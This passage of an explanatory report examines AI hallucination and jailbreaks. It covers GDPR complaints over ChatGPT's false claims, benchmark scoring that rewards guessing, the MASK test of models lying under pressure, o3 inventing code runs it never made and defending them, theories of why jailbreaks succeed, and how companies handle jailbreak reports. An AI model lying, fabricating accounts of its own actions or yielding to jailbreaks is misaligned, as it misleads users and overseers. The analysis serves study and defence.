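Data protection law covers some failures that these incident laws leave out. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies throughout the European Economic Area, requires personal data to be accurate and organizations to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. The person concerned can complain to a national authority without having to prove physical harm or show why the model went wrong.

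In April 2024 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed a complaint with the Austrian data protection authority about ChatGPT, which had repeatedly given a public figure the wrong date of birth. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date and could only block certain answers, which would also block other information about the person. The complaint treated a wrong birthday, which most people would regard as an ordinary capability failure, as a possible breach of law.

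A second complaint, to the Norwegian authority in March 2025, concerned a much more harmful answer. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely replied that he had murdered two of his sons and gone to prison for 21 years. The answer also included correct details, such as his home town. noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the statement, change the model and pay a fine.

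When noyb filed the second complaint, the first had led to little enforcement. Austria had passed it to the Irish Data Protection Commission because OpenAI's European business is in Ireland. In March 2025, almost a year after noyb had filed it, the Commission was still working on it. Holmen had a partial remedy before any ruling, because OpenAI had connected ChatGPT to web search and the chatbot no longer repeated the story. noyb argued that the false information might remain inside the model, where Holmen could neither see nor correct it.

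That argument raises a legal question that doesn't arise with an ordinary database, because a language model has no record for Holmen that an engineer could edit. The Hamburg data protection authority argued in 2024 that a model does not itself store personal data, although its answers can contain such data. On that view, a company might comply by fixing or blocking the answer. If the model does contain personal data, the duty to correct could require changes to its training, which would be far more expensive. The European data protection authorities' joint task force on ChatGPT concluded in 2024 that warning users about unreliable answers is useful but not enough to satisfy the accuracy rule.

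A company decides for itself what goes into a system card and makes the initial judgment on whether an incident meets a statutory definition. Under the GDPR, the person a model has described can demand a correction, and an authority can order one and impose a fine of up to 4% of worldwide annual turnover. But the GDPR's accuracy rule protects people only from false statements about themselves. If ChatGPT invents a drug dose, the patient who asked can't complain under this rule, because none of their personal data is wrong.

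## Hallucination treated as a capability problem

When a chatbot invents a drug dose or a court case, the obvious explanation is that it didn't know the answer, and developers have mostly acted on that explanation. They train models on more text, connect them to search engines and document collections, and track progress with tests that count correct answers. The remaining errors can be expensive. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, mentions lawyers who had to pay $5,000 for submitting research that cited invented cases.

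### What more knowledge and search have achieved

Models now know much more than they did a year ago. AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, asks models hard factual questions in fields such as law, health and software, without search tools. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did best among the late-2025 systems that VentureBeat compared, answering 54% of questions correctly. In spring 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 first with 57%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 now leads with 68% in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, even though Artificial Analysis has removed questions that had become too easy.

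Search helps as well. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, accept that models with access to documents hallucinate less, and ChatGPT stopped repeating the murder story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen once OpenAI connected it to the web. But Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, point out that a test of final answers can't distinguish an agent that searches because it recognized a gap in its knowledge from one that looks everything up. The second agent has no defense when the search tool fails, which is the situation that OpenAI simulated for GPT-6 Astra.

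More capable models have not always made fewer false statements. OpenAI's April 2025 system card for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini reported that o3 hallucinated on 33% of the questions in PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, and o4-mini on 48%, compared with 16% for the older o1. o3 also gave more correct answers than o1, and OpenAI attributed both increases to o3 making more claims overall. Those models have since been replaced, but Yona and colleagues cite several studies in which longer reasoning raised hallucination rates or made models less willing to decline a question.

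### How to read a hallucination rate

Artificial Analysis defines its rate in an unusual way:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong + partly correct + declined)

The formula for the hallucination rate excludes correct answers, so the rate describes what a model does when it can't give the right answer. As The Decoder notes, a high rate indicates overconfidence but is a poor measure of ignorance. Gemini 3 Pro's 88% rate applies only to the 46% of questions it failed to get right, so it hallucinated on about 40% of all questions.

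Live in the Future, a technology site, gives GPT-5.5 a hallucination rate of 86% and wrongly concludes that the model produces about 1.51 confident falsehoods for every correct answer. The site divided 86 by 57, the percentage of questions the model answered correctly. But the 86% applies only to the questions it did not answer correctly, so the correct ratio is about 0.65.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which rewards correct answers, penalizes wrong ones and does neither for refusals. The published scores match the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, so the missing figures in the table can be calculated the same way, and they are rounded.

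| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (late 2025) | 54% | 40% | 6% | 88% | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 (spring 2026) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (November 2026) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (November 2026) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

Fable 5.1 answers the most questions correctly, but when it doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one about two times in three instead of declining to answer. Gemini 4 Carbon gives fewer correct answers and far fewer wrong ones. A company would prefer Fable 5.1 if it judged models by accuracy and Carbon if it judged them by net score. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but its net score is outside the top three, so it can't be answering much more than half of the questions correctly.

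Abstention has therefore improved quickly in some models. The lowest rate in VentureBeat's comparison was 48%, and Artificial Analysis recorded a low of 17% in spring 2026. The change in the questions probably affects this rate less than it affects accuracy, because a question that every model gets right hardly changes the rate. Secondhand figures should be treated with care, though, since VentureBeat reported 51% for GPT-5.1 and The Decoder reported 81%.

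### Why training on true text still produces false statements

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, asked why a model would state falsehoods even if every sentence in its training data were true. Their central idea is that writing true statements is at least as hard as recognizing them. A revised version of their paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

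They begin with a set of plausible texts and divide it into valid ones, *V*, and errors, *E*. Then they imagine an exam called Is-It-Valid. Half of its items come from real training text and are valid. The other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this exam if one labels a text "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors. In words, the result is that a model's rate of false output is at least about twice its rate of mistakes on the exam. In symbols:

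err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv is its failure rate on the exam. The second term is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, is a weak measure of calibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model assigns to texts above the threshold and the share of real language those texts make up. Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. If δ were large, scaling those probabilities up or down would improve the predictions, and training would tend to make that change.

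The factor of 2 comes from comparing the exam with free writing. Errors make up half of the exam and are all equally likely, so each has a probability of 1/(2|*E*|). If the model gives an error a probability above 1/|*E*|, it fails that exam item and writes the error at least twice as often as the exam contains it. The model can also fail by giving valid texts too low a probability. If δ is small, the model gives low-probability texts about as much total probability as real language does. Very little of that can go to valid texts, since they are few and each gets at most 1/|*E*|, so most of it goes to errors.

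A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the second term is 2/364, or about 0.5%. If a model misjudged 10% of the exam items and δ were zero, at least about 19.5% of its answers would be false.

Birthdays are hard because no pattern connects a name to a date. For facts like these, Kalai and colleagues prove a more specific bound. Let sr be the singleton rate, the share of *N* training examples that state a fact found only once in the data, and let |*E*_c| be the number of wrong answers to question *c*. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

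err ≥ sr − 2/min|*E*_c| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing. If many facts appear exactly once in a sample, many others probably don't appear at all, and the model has to guess those. For example, Kalai and colleagues say that if 20% of birthdays appear once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of questions about birthdays. That holds only for large amounts of data. With δ at zero, the formula gives 19% for a billion examples but only about 8% for a million. In 2023, Kalai and Vempala had proved a simpler version that didn't account for questions or "I don't know" answers.

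Some hallucinations have other causes. Authors and publishers mention a paper's title in many places, so titles should seldom be singletons, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suspect that neural networks store titles less well than databases do. They also report that DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten attempts. R1, its more capable reasoning counterpart, solved the problem by spelling out the word.

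The bound covers models that closely imitate language, so the theorem doesn't make hallucination inevitable. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would predict ordinary text poorly and so have a large δ. Later training can break the imitation by teaching a model to decline to answer, so Kalai and colleagues had to explain why it so often fails to do this.

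### How grading rewards a guess

Kalai and colleagues' explanation is that most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model is 10% sure of a date. Guessing earns 0.1 points on average and declining earns nothing, so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits ignorance. They prove that under this grading, declining is never the best response, whatever the model's beliefs.

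They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error. A model with confidence *q* then expects *q* − (1 − *q*) · *t*/(1 − *t*) points from answering, which is positive exactly when *q* > *t*. For *t* = 0.75, an error loses 3 points. The 2025 paper prints 2, but the formula and the *Nature* version give 3. The model that is 10% sure now expects 0.1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6 points from guessing.

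| Confidence | No penalty | Error costs 1 | Error costs 3 | Error costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | −0.8 | −2.6 | −8.0 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Models differ a great deal in how often they guess. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares two of the company's small models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and did not answer the rest. o4-mini is two points ahead on accuracy, but would be 47 points behind if each wrong answer counted as −1.

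Kalai and colleagues then looked at ten popular benchmarks. Nine, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench, graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, allowed partial credit, but its instructions suggested that admitting ignorance might score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. They therefore doubt that more hallucination tests would help much while the main benchmarks reward guessing.

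The *Nature* version reports an experiment that tested a simple remedy on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The model answers each question twice and declines if the two answers disagree. Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell from 28% to 9% of the questions, and its correct answers from 71% to 61%. All four models lost accuracy, so a company that judged the remedy by accuracy alone would have rejected it.

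They then added the scoring rule to each question, an approach they call an open rubric. With a penalty of 1 point per error, the remedy raised every model's score. Stating the rule without the remedy also raised GPT-5's net score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, although neither model had learned any new facts. But when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the remedy and would have done better by declining every question.

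The experiment supports the claim about incentives, with some limits. The remedy also appeared to raise accuracy in the test with no penalty, but Kalai and colleagues had changed it for that test so that the model chose the better of its two answers instead of declining. They concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, which makes open rubrics less realistic than ordinary questions. The main limit is that they prove guessing raises scores on these benchmarks but don't show how much any company trains towards them. Most of them worked for a company that could have trained its models to decline regardless of leaderboards, and by the time their first paper came out, it had released one that declined half of the questions in SimpleQA.

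### Whether the scoreboards changed

At least one influential scoreboard now penalizes guessing. When Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025, it complained that every major evaluation had encouraged models to attempt every question (Artificial Analysis, 2025). It found that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly on hard questions. Its paper, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), cites Kalai and colleagues to explain why the benchmark deducts points for errors.

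Artificial Analysis also added the results to its Intelligence Index, a general ranking that developers often quote. In version 4, according to VentureBeat, accuracy and the hallucination rate each counted for 6.25%. The *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now gives accuracy 10% and the hallucination rate 5%, so the index rewards knowledge more, and declining to answer less, than it did in version 4.

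If a model answers a share *c* of the questions correctly and declines the rest, answering one more raises its expected score when the odds of being right, *q*/(1 − *q*), exceed the ratio of the hallucination weight to the accuracy weight, divided by 1 − *c*. For a model that answers 60% correctly, the break-even confidence was 71% under the old weights and is 56% under the new ones. The index still discourages wild guesses, but it now rewards some guesses that the old version penalized.

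Other changes are smaller. Kalai and colleagues mention the "net score" in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, which adds a point for a correct answer and subtracts one for an error. Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, now gives no credit to a document that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. Such a document scores the same as a failed task, not lower. Humanity's Last Exam, one of the nine benchmarks with right-or-wrong grading, has a revised edition with refined questions, but Artificial Analysis still grades it by checking whether each answer matches the expected one.

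Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers rarely report how their most advanced models do on benchmarks for responsible AI.

### Can a model tell its errors from its knowledge?

Better incentives may not be enough, because a model can decline a question only if it detects that its answer may be wrong. Yona and colleagues argue that most progress on factual questions has come from giving models more facts, and very little from making them better at detecting which facts they lack. They suspect that improving this ability is inherently difficult.

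Their argument depends on separating calibration from discrimination, which is the ability to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The model in the earlier funding example that was always 60% sure had perfect calibration and no discrimination. Researchers often measure discrimination with AUROC, the probability that the model is more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1.

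On realistic factual questions, Yona and colleagues find published AUROC values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation, a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 is wrong 25% of the time. To cut its error rate to 5%, it must withhold 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 it must still withhold about 28%, and this share falls below 5% only at 0.95 or more, which they say no current method reaches on such questions.

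The *Nature* experiment suggests that the first reductions in errors sacrifice fewer correct answers than later ones. Gemini 3 Pro removed about two thirds of its errors by giving up 14% of its correct answers. This doesn't contradict the simulation, because 9% of its answers were still wrong, and removing the last errors usually sacrifices the most correct answers. The gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.1 looks similar, with one model giving nine points fewer correct answers and seventeen points fewer wrong ones.

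Yona and colleagues propose that a model can express uncertainty instead of having to either answer outright or decline. Under this approach, which they call faithful uncertainty, a model should express as much doubt as it has, meaning how likely it is to give a conflicting answer if asked again. A model with 60% confidence could then give its answer as a guess. If it declined all such questions, users would lose the six in ten answers that were correct. Yona and colleagues call the wider ability to notice one's own uncertainty and act on it metacognition, and they expect agents to need it to decide when to search and which sources to trust.

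Their proposal would count only confident errors as hallucinations, so some of the improvement would come from the new definition. A patient who acts on a wrong dose is still in danger if the model hedged, although the hedge gives them a reason to check. Yona and colleagues accept that a model would still be confident in some false answers, and that only more knowledge can correct these. They also warn that a model might learn to hedge whenever a question mentions someone obscure, regardless of how uncertain it is.

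Yona and colleagues respond to several objections. One is that users prefer decisive answers. They reply that a model can flag a single date or line of code as uncertain without hedging everything else. Another is that models may already represent the truth internally, and researchers just need better ways to read it out. They think it is worth looking for such a signal but doubt that it covers every obscure fact.

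### What a model says under pressure

Accuracy tests can't detect when a model states something false despite having the correct information. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures this directly. Its researchers give the model a "pressure prompt" that creates a reason to lie, and another model identifies which claim the answer makes. They then ask about the same claim three times without pressure to find out what the model believes. An answer that contradicts the belief counts as a lie. The researchers put evasive answers and cases with no settled belief in a separate category. They also compare the belief with the facts to score accuracy separately.

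The benchmark has more than 1,500 examples. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), which uses it to test a way of making models more honest, the pressure takes six forms. Some prompts give the model private facts and encourage it to tell the user something different. Some test whether it defends a falsehood it has already stated, and others ask it to continue a draft that contains one. The rest concern well-known facts, invented statistics and requests for disinformation.

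The MASK researchers found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest, and that leading models often lied under pressure. TruthfulQA scores, by contrast, rose closely with capability. If the MASK pattern holds, more knowledge will not stop models from lying. The result is hard to interpret, though, because several of the prompts practically ask for a lie. A model that writes disinformation on request may be too obedient, which is a different problem from deceiving the person who relies on it.

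MASK also helps separate lying from ordinary hallucination. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. A model that changes its answer every time has no settled belief to contradict, so its answers would not count as lies under MASK.

### Actions that never happened

Models also make false statements about themselves. In April 2025 Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, tested a pre-release version of o3 and found that it often claimed to have run code, although it had no tool to do so. When users questioned the claim, the model frequently defended it with more invented details, in one case a laptop it said it had used.

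The singleton theorem doesn't explain this, because the record of which tools a model has and what it did with them is usually in the conversation, whereas a birthday may be missing from the training data. Transluce did suggest that some information could be missing, since OpenAI's reasoning models did not see their own earlier reasoning in later turns. A user who asked how the model had reached an answer was therefore asking about something it no longer had. Transluce also raised the possibility that training had rewarded correct results without rewarding an admission that a task was impossible.

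Later work by Yang and colleagues suggests that such inventions are only a small part of coding agents' false claims. Xu and colleagues' paired tasks also point to a cause other than missing facts.

Yona and colleagues cite Joglekar and colleagues (2025), who trained models to confess. The models learned to admit deliberate violations of safety rules, but the training did not carry over to hallucinations. Yona and colleagues take this as evidence that a model can't report an error it doesn't detect. If they are right, inventing a test run and inventing a birthday need different remedies, even if both are counted in the same hallucination rate.

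### Did the capability route neglect anything?

Critics say that the focus on knowledge left abstention, calibration and honesty about a model's own actions without enough attention.

The charge is largely right about how scoreboards treat abstention, but research has not neglected it. Kalai and colleagues cite work from as early as 1970 on when to reject a doubtful answer. They also note that people use accuracy as the headline figure for SimpleQA, which its designers did not intend. The refusal rate of OpenAI's small models rose from 1% for o4-mini to 52% for GPT-5-thinking-mini, so somebody at the company had worked on abstention before the 2025 paper appeared. But that work made the newer model look slightly worse on accuracy. In the *Nature* version of the paper, GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini once the rubric called for both models to guess.

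OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 included charts of the model's confidence before and after reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The model was well calibrated before this stage and less so after it. OpenAI therefore knew that its own process was damaging a useful signal, yet Yona and colleagues still list preserving that signal as an open problem in 2026. This looks like neglect, although the problem may simply be hard.

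Honesty about a model's own actions is the hardest area to call neglected today. It was rarely measured systematically before 2025, partly because few models had tools whose use they could misreport. OpenAI's broken-search test for Astra now measures one form of it, but OpenAI reports the result under alignment. A team judged by the company's hallucination rates could therefore succeed without improving this kind of honesty.

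### Why an alignment label could misdirect effort too

Many hallucinations seem to involve no aim. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, found that small changes to a question often change the answer while overall accuracy stays about the same, and they conclude that many hallucinations are random guesses. Such errors would not count as competent violations under Open Philanthropy's test. An alignment team that searched for a motive behind them would waste its time, and one that trained models to be more candid might face the same limit as the confession experiment.

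In a middle category of hallucinations, the model has the facts but uses them badly. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote descriptions that fit two similar scientists, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. Across eight configurations of leading models and 2,925 questions, the share of wrong choices ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. For many of the wrong choices, the model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately.

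Hu and colleagues also wrote 500 everyday questions in which a tempting answer breaks a physical or practical constraint in the question. Gemini made 18 mistakes, GPT 44, Claude 81 and DeepSeek 182. More facts would not have helped, since each question contained what the model needed. Hu and colleagues call the cause "inference misalignment", meaning that common associations from training overpower the details of the question. Their theory involves no goal or intention to mislead, so it would be a mistake to send the problem to an alignment team because of its name.

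Still, GPT-5 gained 13 points when the prompt included a sentence about scoring, which is hard to explain if hallucination is purely a capability problem. The sentence added no knowledge, so some of the model's wrong answers came from a habit of guessing that it could drop when prompted. Its negative scores at higher penalties are evidence of a capability problem too, because the model couldn't reliably tell which answers to withhold even when told the penalty. A company could run the same comparison on its own models before assigning the work. Errors that disappear when the prompt states the penalty would go to the people who set training rewards, and the rest to those who work on knowledge, reasoning and confidence.

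## Jailbreaks treated as a robustness and security problem

A model that invents someone's birthday may lack the information, but one that gives correct instructions for a weapon after a jailbreak has the information and would have refused an ordinary request. Few people therefore treat jailbreaks as a capability problem. Researchers mostly study them as robustness failures, using methods from image recognition. When an outsider reports a jailbreak to a company, security staff often decide whether to accept the report, under rules that come from software.

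### What jailbreak research inherited

In the early 2010s, researchers discovered that tiny changes to a picture, often invisible to people, could make an image classifier mislabel it. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. One group would publish a defense, another would break it, and both reported a success rate, usually the share of pictures on which the attack worked.

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, describe the worst that an attacker can do as a maximum:

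δ*(x) = max d(f(x), f(x̃)) over all x̃ in C(x)

Here x is the original input, f is the model, C(x) is the set of altered inputs the attacker may use, and d measures how far apart two outputs are. For an image classifier, C and d are easy to define. C(x) could contain every picture whose pixels differ from the original by less than a fixed amount, and d could be 1 if the label changes and 0 if it doesn't. Researchers can rarely compute the maximum exactly, but a successful attack gives a lower bound on it, and a mathematical proof, called a certificate, can give an upper bound.

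Progress was slow even with such clear definitions. By early 2023, one of the best defenses correctly labeled 74% of ordinary pictures from the standard ImageNet collection but only 43% of attacked ones, according to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI. Most new defenses failed when other researchers tested them, often with standard attacks that already existed when the defenses came out. In a 2024 talk, FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, counted about 10,000 papers on adversarial examples and said that nobody yet knew how to solve the problem (Gleave (2024), in *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*).

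Schwinn and colleagues argue that research on chatbots is repeating this cycle in a setting where C and d are much harder to define. A user can type anything, so the altered inputs have no natural limit, and there is no good measure of distance because two answers can share no words and mean the same thing. People disagree about whether an answer is harmful, and some answers are neither a refusal nor real help, for example when the model agrees to a request and then gives wrong instructions. Early studies searched answers for fixed phrases. Later ones mostly use another AI model as the judge, and Schwinn and colleagues cite findings that such judges are often only slightly better than chance. If the judge is a commercial product, its maker may also change it between studies.

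One criticism of jailbreak tests is that they mix two questions: which rules a developer chose, and how well those rules hold under attack. Some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, although some developers never trained their models to refuse it. Suppose a benchmark contains 200 requests, of which 40 ask for copyrighted text. A model with no rule against copying may fail 20% of the test before anyone attacks it. A reader who sees only the total score would mistake the developer's choice for a weakness in the model's defenses.

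Image researchers also had a simple way to catch a faulty test. An attacker with no limits can replace the whole picture, so the attack should always succeed, and if it doesn't, something is wrong with the test. Schwinn and colleagues say this check doesn't carry over to chatbots, because automatic attacks often failed against them even without limits, while skilled people succeeded. So when a defense stops an automatic attack, the attack may just have been weak.

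They recommend testing one kind of harm at a time, on open models that others can rerun, with shared leaderboards. They also want academics to stop competing to break commercial products, since nobody can repeat those results once the company changes the model. But open models usually run without the filters that companies place around their products, so results on them may be weak evidence about the chatbots most people use. The studies they cite on automatic judges date from 2024 or earlier, and such judges have probably improved since.

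### Why the rule gives way

Calling a jailbreak a robustness failure describes when a rule fails but not why. One explanation is that models handle unfamiliar input badly, whatever their rules. The best evidence for this comes from outside language models. FAR.AI researchers trained a program to beat KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human. They used less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and their program won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. Nobody had trained KataGo to refuse anything, so its weakness can't come from a moral rule that it failed to adopt. FAR.AI concluded that most adversarial examples look like incompetence. If so, many jailbreaks would not meet Open Philanthropy's criterion for a competent violation.

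Alexander Wei and co-authors offered a different explanation of jailbreaks in *Jailbroken* (2023). Developers train a model to follow instructions and also to refuse harmful ones, and a prompt can set these two objectives against each other. They also argued that safety training covers fewer kinds of input than general training does, so a model may understand a kind of request that it never learned to refuse.

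A third explanation is that the model never adopted the rule as an aim. *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, an online essay, supports this by considering only obviously harmful requests, such as help with attacking a hospital's computers. It argues that the model knows these requests are harmful and seems to know it even while it complies. The model's training never rewarded such answers, and companies have strong financial and legal reasons to prevent them, yet new jailbreaks keep appearing after each repair. The essay concludes that models learned narrow habits that produce refusals on familiar requests. Researchers call this inner misalignment, meaning that training appears to succeed but the model has learned something other than the intended goal.

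One objection from readers of the essay was that a language model can play many characters, and some jailbreaks replace the helpful assistant with another one. On this view, the assistant is still aligned but is no longer the one answering. The author replied that the safety of the whole model is what matters, and that a developer who had solved the problem would have made the assistant hard to displace.

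The other objection was that some users lie, describing circumstances in which helping would be right, and the model believes them. The objector called such a model gullible and thought its response suggested that it had absorbed moral rules, since the lie would otherwise have no effect. Another reader doubted that most jailbreaks work this way. Nobody in the discussion counted how many do, though the objector believed that there are collections of real jailbreaks someone could use to find out.

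| Explanation | What would support it | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| The model mishandles unusual input | Its answer changes with details that don't affect the meaning | Train on more attacks; filter requests |
| Two trained objectives conflict | It refuses again when nothing in the prompt competes with the rule | Change which objective wins in training |
| It never adopted the rule as an aim | It recognizes the harm, no other instruction competes, and it still complies | Change how training instills the rule |
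| The user deceived it | It refuses once it has the true facts | Verify users' claims; give unverified users less |

Each of the four explanations may be true of some jailbreaks, and one jailbreak may have several causes. The first and third are especially hard to tell apart because both predict failures in unfamiliar settings. The essay favors the third because models seem to know the rule they break. But the evidence for this is what a model says about a request, and, as with the dilemmas of Choi and Kwon, a model can state a fact correctly without the fact affecting what it does.

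In his 2024 talk, Gleave thought that some safety training was shallow and that some reward signals might accidentally favor harmful answers. He expected that enough training on attacks would remove some kinds of jailbreak, but suspected that manipulation resembling social engineering might work better on more capable models.

### Was robustness already well staffed?

FAR.AI wrote its essay for people deciding what to work on, and advised them to be selective about adversarial robustness. The machine-learning community had already studied the subject a great deal and made only modest progress. FAR.AI preferred fault-tolerant alignment, its term for ways to supervise an AI system that still work when some of the supervising AI systems can be fooled. It considered this subject highly neglected.

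The essay did not claim that robustness was unimportant or nearly solved. It gave subjective estimates of a 20% chance that researchers would solve the problem before AI transforms the economy, a 45% chance that they would solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never would. A footnote added that people worried about catastrophic risk had given robustness comparatively little attention. Most existing work dealt with small changes to images, and the essay listed language models among the underexplored subjects. So the crowding was mainly in image research, and far fewer people worked on the newer problem of chatbots that break their rules.

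Some safety researchers reply that crowding is a reason for one person to choose another subject, but a poor reason for the whole field to leave out robustness. An organization with a dozen researchers might skip it, but a field that hopes to employ 10,000 people can't put them all on two or three popular topics. One advocate of this view still thought robustness should make up no more than 5 or 10% of the work safety-focused researchers were then doing, so the disagreement with FAR.AI was fairly small.

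How much work robustness needs depends partly on whether larger models resist attacks without special effort. Gleave described experiments on Pythia, a family of open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). His team trained the models to classify text, for example as spam or not, so it was clear whether an attack had worked. On spam, the attack success rate fell from about 90% for the smallest models to about 10% for the largest. But that drop took a thousandfold increase in size, and size helped much less on other tasks.

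Training the models on attacks was a more efficient way to protect them. When Gleave's team doubled the computation used for this training, an attacker needed about twice as much computation to do equally well. But the defender started out using far more computation than the attacker. If a defender needs 1,000 units to make an attacker use 1, it needs 2,000 to make the attacker use 2. Gleave called the balance "very offense dominated" but suggested that the largest developers try this training, since they have far more computing power than his organization. His models were tiny by current standards and he tested them on simple tasks, so the numbers may not apply to a modern chatbot.

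AI companies have since put many more people on the problem. In the month before it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic also says it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

### Where a report of a jailbreak goes

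Software companies have long paid outsiders who find flaws and report them privately, through vulnerability reward programs, also called bug bounties. These programs suit flaws that cross a security boundary, such as one that lets a stranger read your email. AI companies have had to decide whether a jailbreak counts.

Google's 2023 rules for security reports excluded jailbreaks. They accepted reports of planted text that changes a victim's account without the victim noticing, but not cases in which people use a product to produce forbidden, misleading or false content "in your own session", with jailbreaks and hallucinations named as examples. Google told people to report these through a separate channel for content problems. Jailbreaks and hallucinations have largely different causes, but in both cases only the person who asked for the bad answer sees it. That is a reasonable test of whether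 an attacker has crossed a security boundary, but a bad test of danger when the person asking wants to build a weapon that would harm other people.

Google opened a dedicated AI reward program in 2025, paying up to $20,000 for attacks that alter a victim's account or data in its main products. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the program excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues. Google calls these content-related issues and says a reward program isn't "the right format" for them. It asks people to report them with the feedback tools inside each product, which also record the model and the context. A prompt injection that changes someone's account would presumably still qualify because of that effect.

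On 25 March 2026, OpenAI added a program for safety and abuse reports to its existing one for security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). The new program excludes jailbreaks but accepts third-party prompt injection if the attack tricks a victim's agent into a harmful action or a leak at least half the time. The two teams may pass reports between the programs "depending on scope and ownership", so OpenAI openly says that a report's category helps decide who owns it.

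The 50% rule is sensible for sorting reports, because models behave differently between runs and staff need to reproduce a problem. But it is a weak guide to harm. If a stranger planted text in 1,000 software projects and it fooled coding agents 30% of the time, the attack would not qualify, even though about 300 projects would receive a false report that their tests had passed.

Both companies also give reasons related to how flaws are fixed. OpenAI will consider a flaw outside its list if it leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Google has said that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Bounties work best when a single patch fixes the problem, and a company that paid for every jailbreak might pay repeatedly for variations of the same weakness. Still, this reasoning leaves outsiders with the fewest ways to report the flaws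 that are hardest to fix.

The exception is a private program for biology. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made a temporary contest permanent and doubled the top reward from $25,000 to $50,000. To win it, a researcher must find a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests, and use it to pass a biosafety test that OpenAI sets in advance. Researchers must apply and, if accepted, sign a non-disclosure agreement.

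### Reports that reached no one

Outsiders who don't fit these programs may have nobody to report to. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, describe a case from October 2025 in which Rich Barton-Cooper, of the research training program MATS, found a universal jailbreak in a model made by xAI, now SpaceXAI. The company's bounty rules excluded problems with models and gave a safety email address instead. He emailed screenshots that included redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

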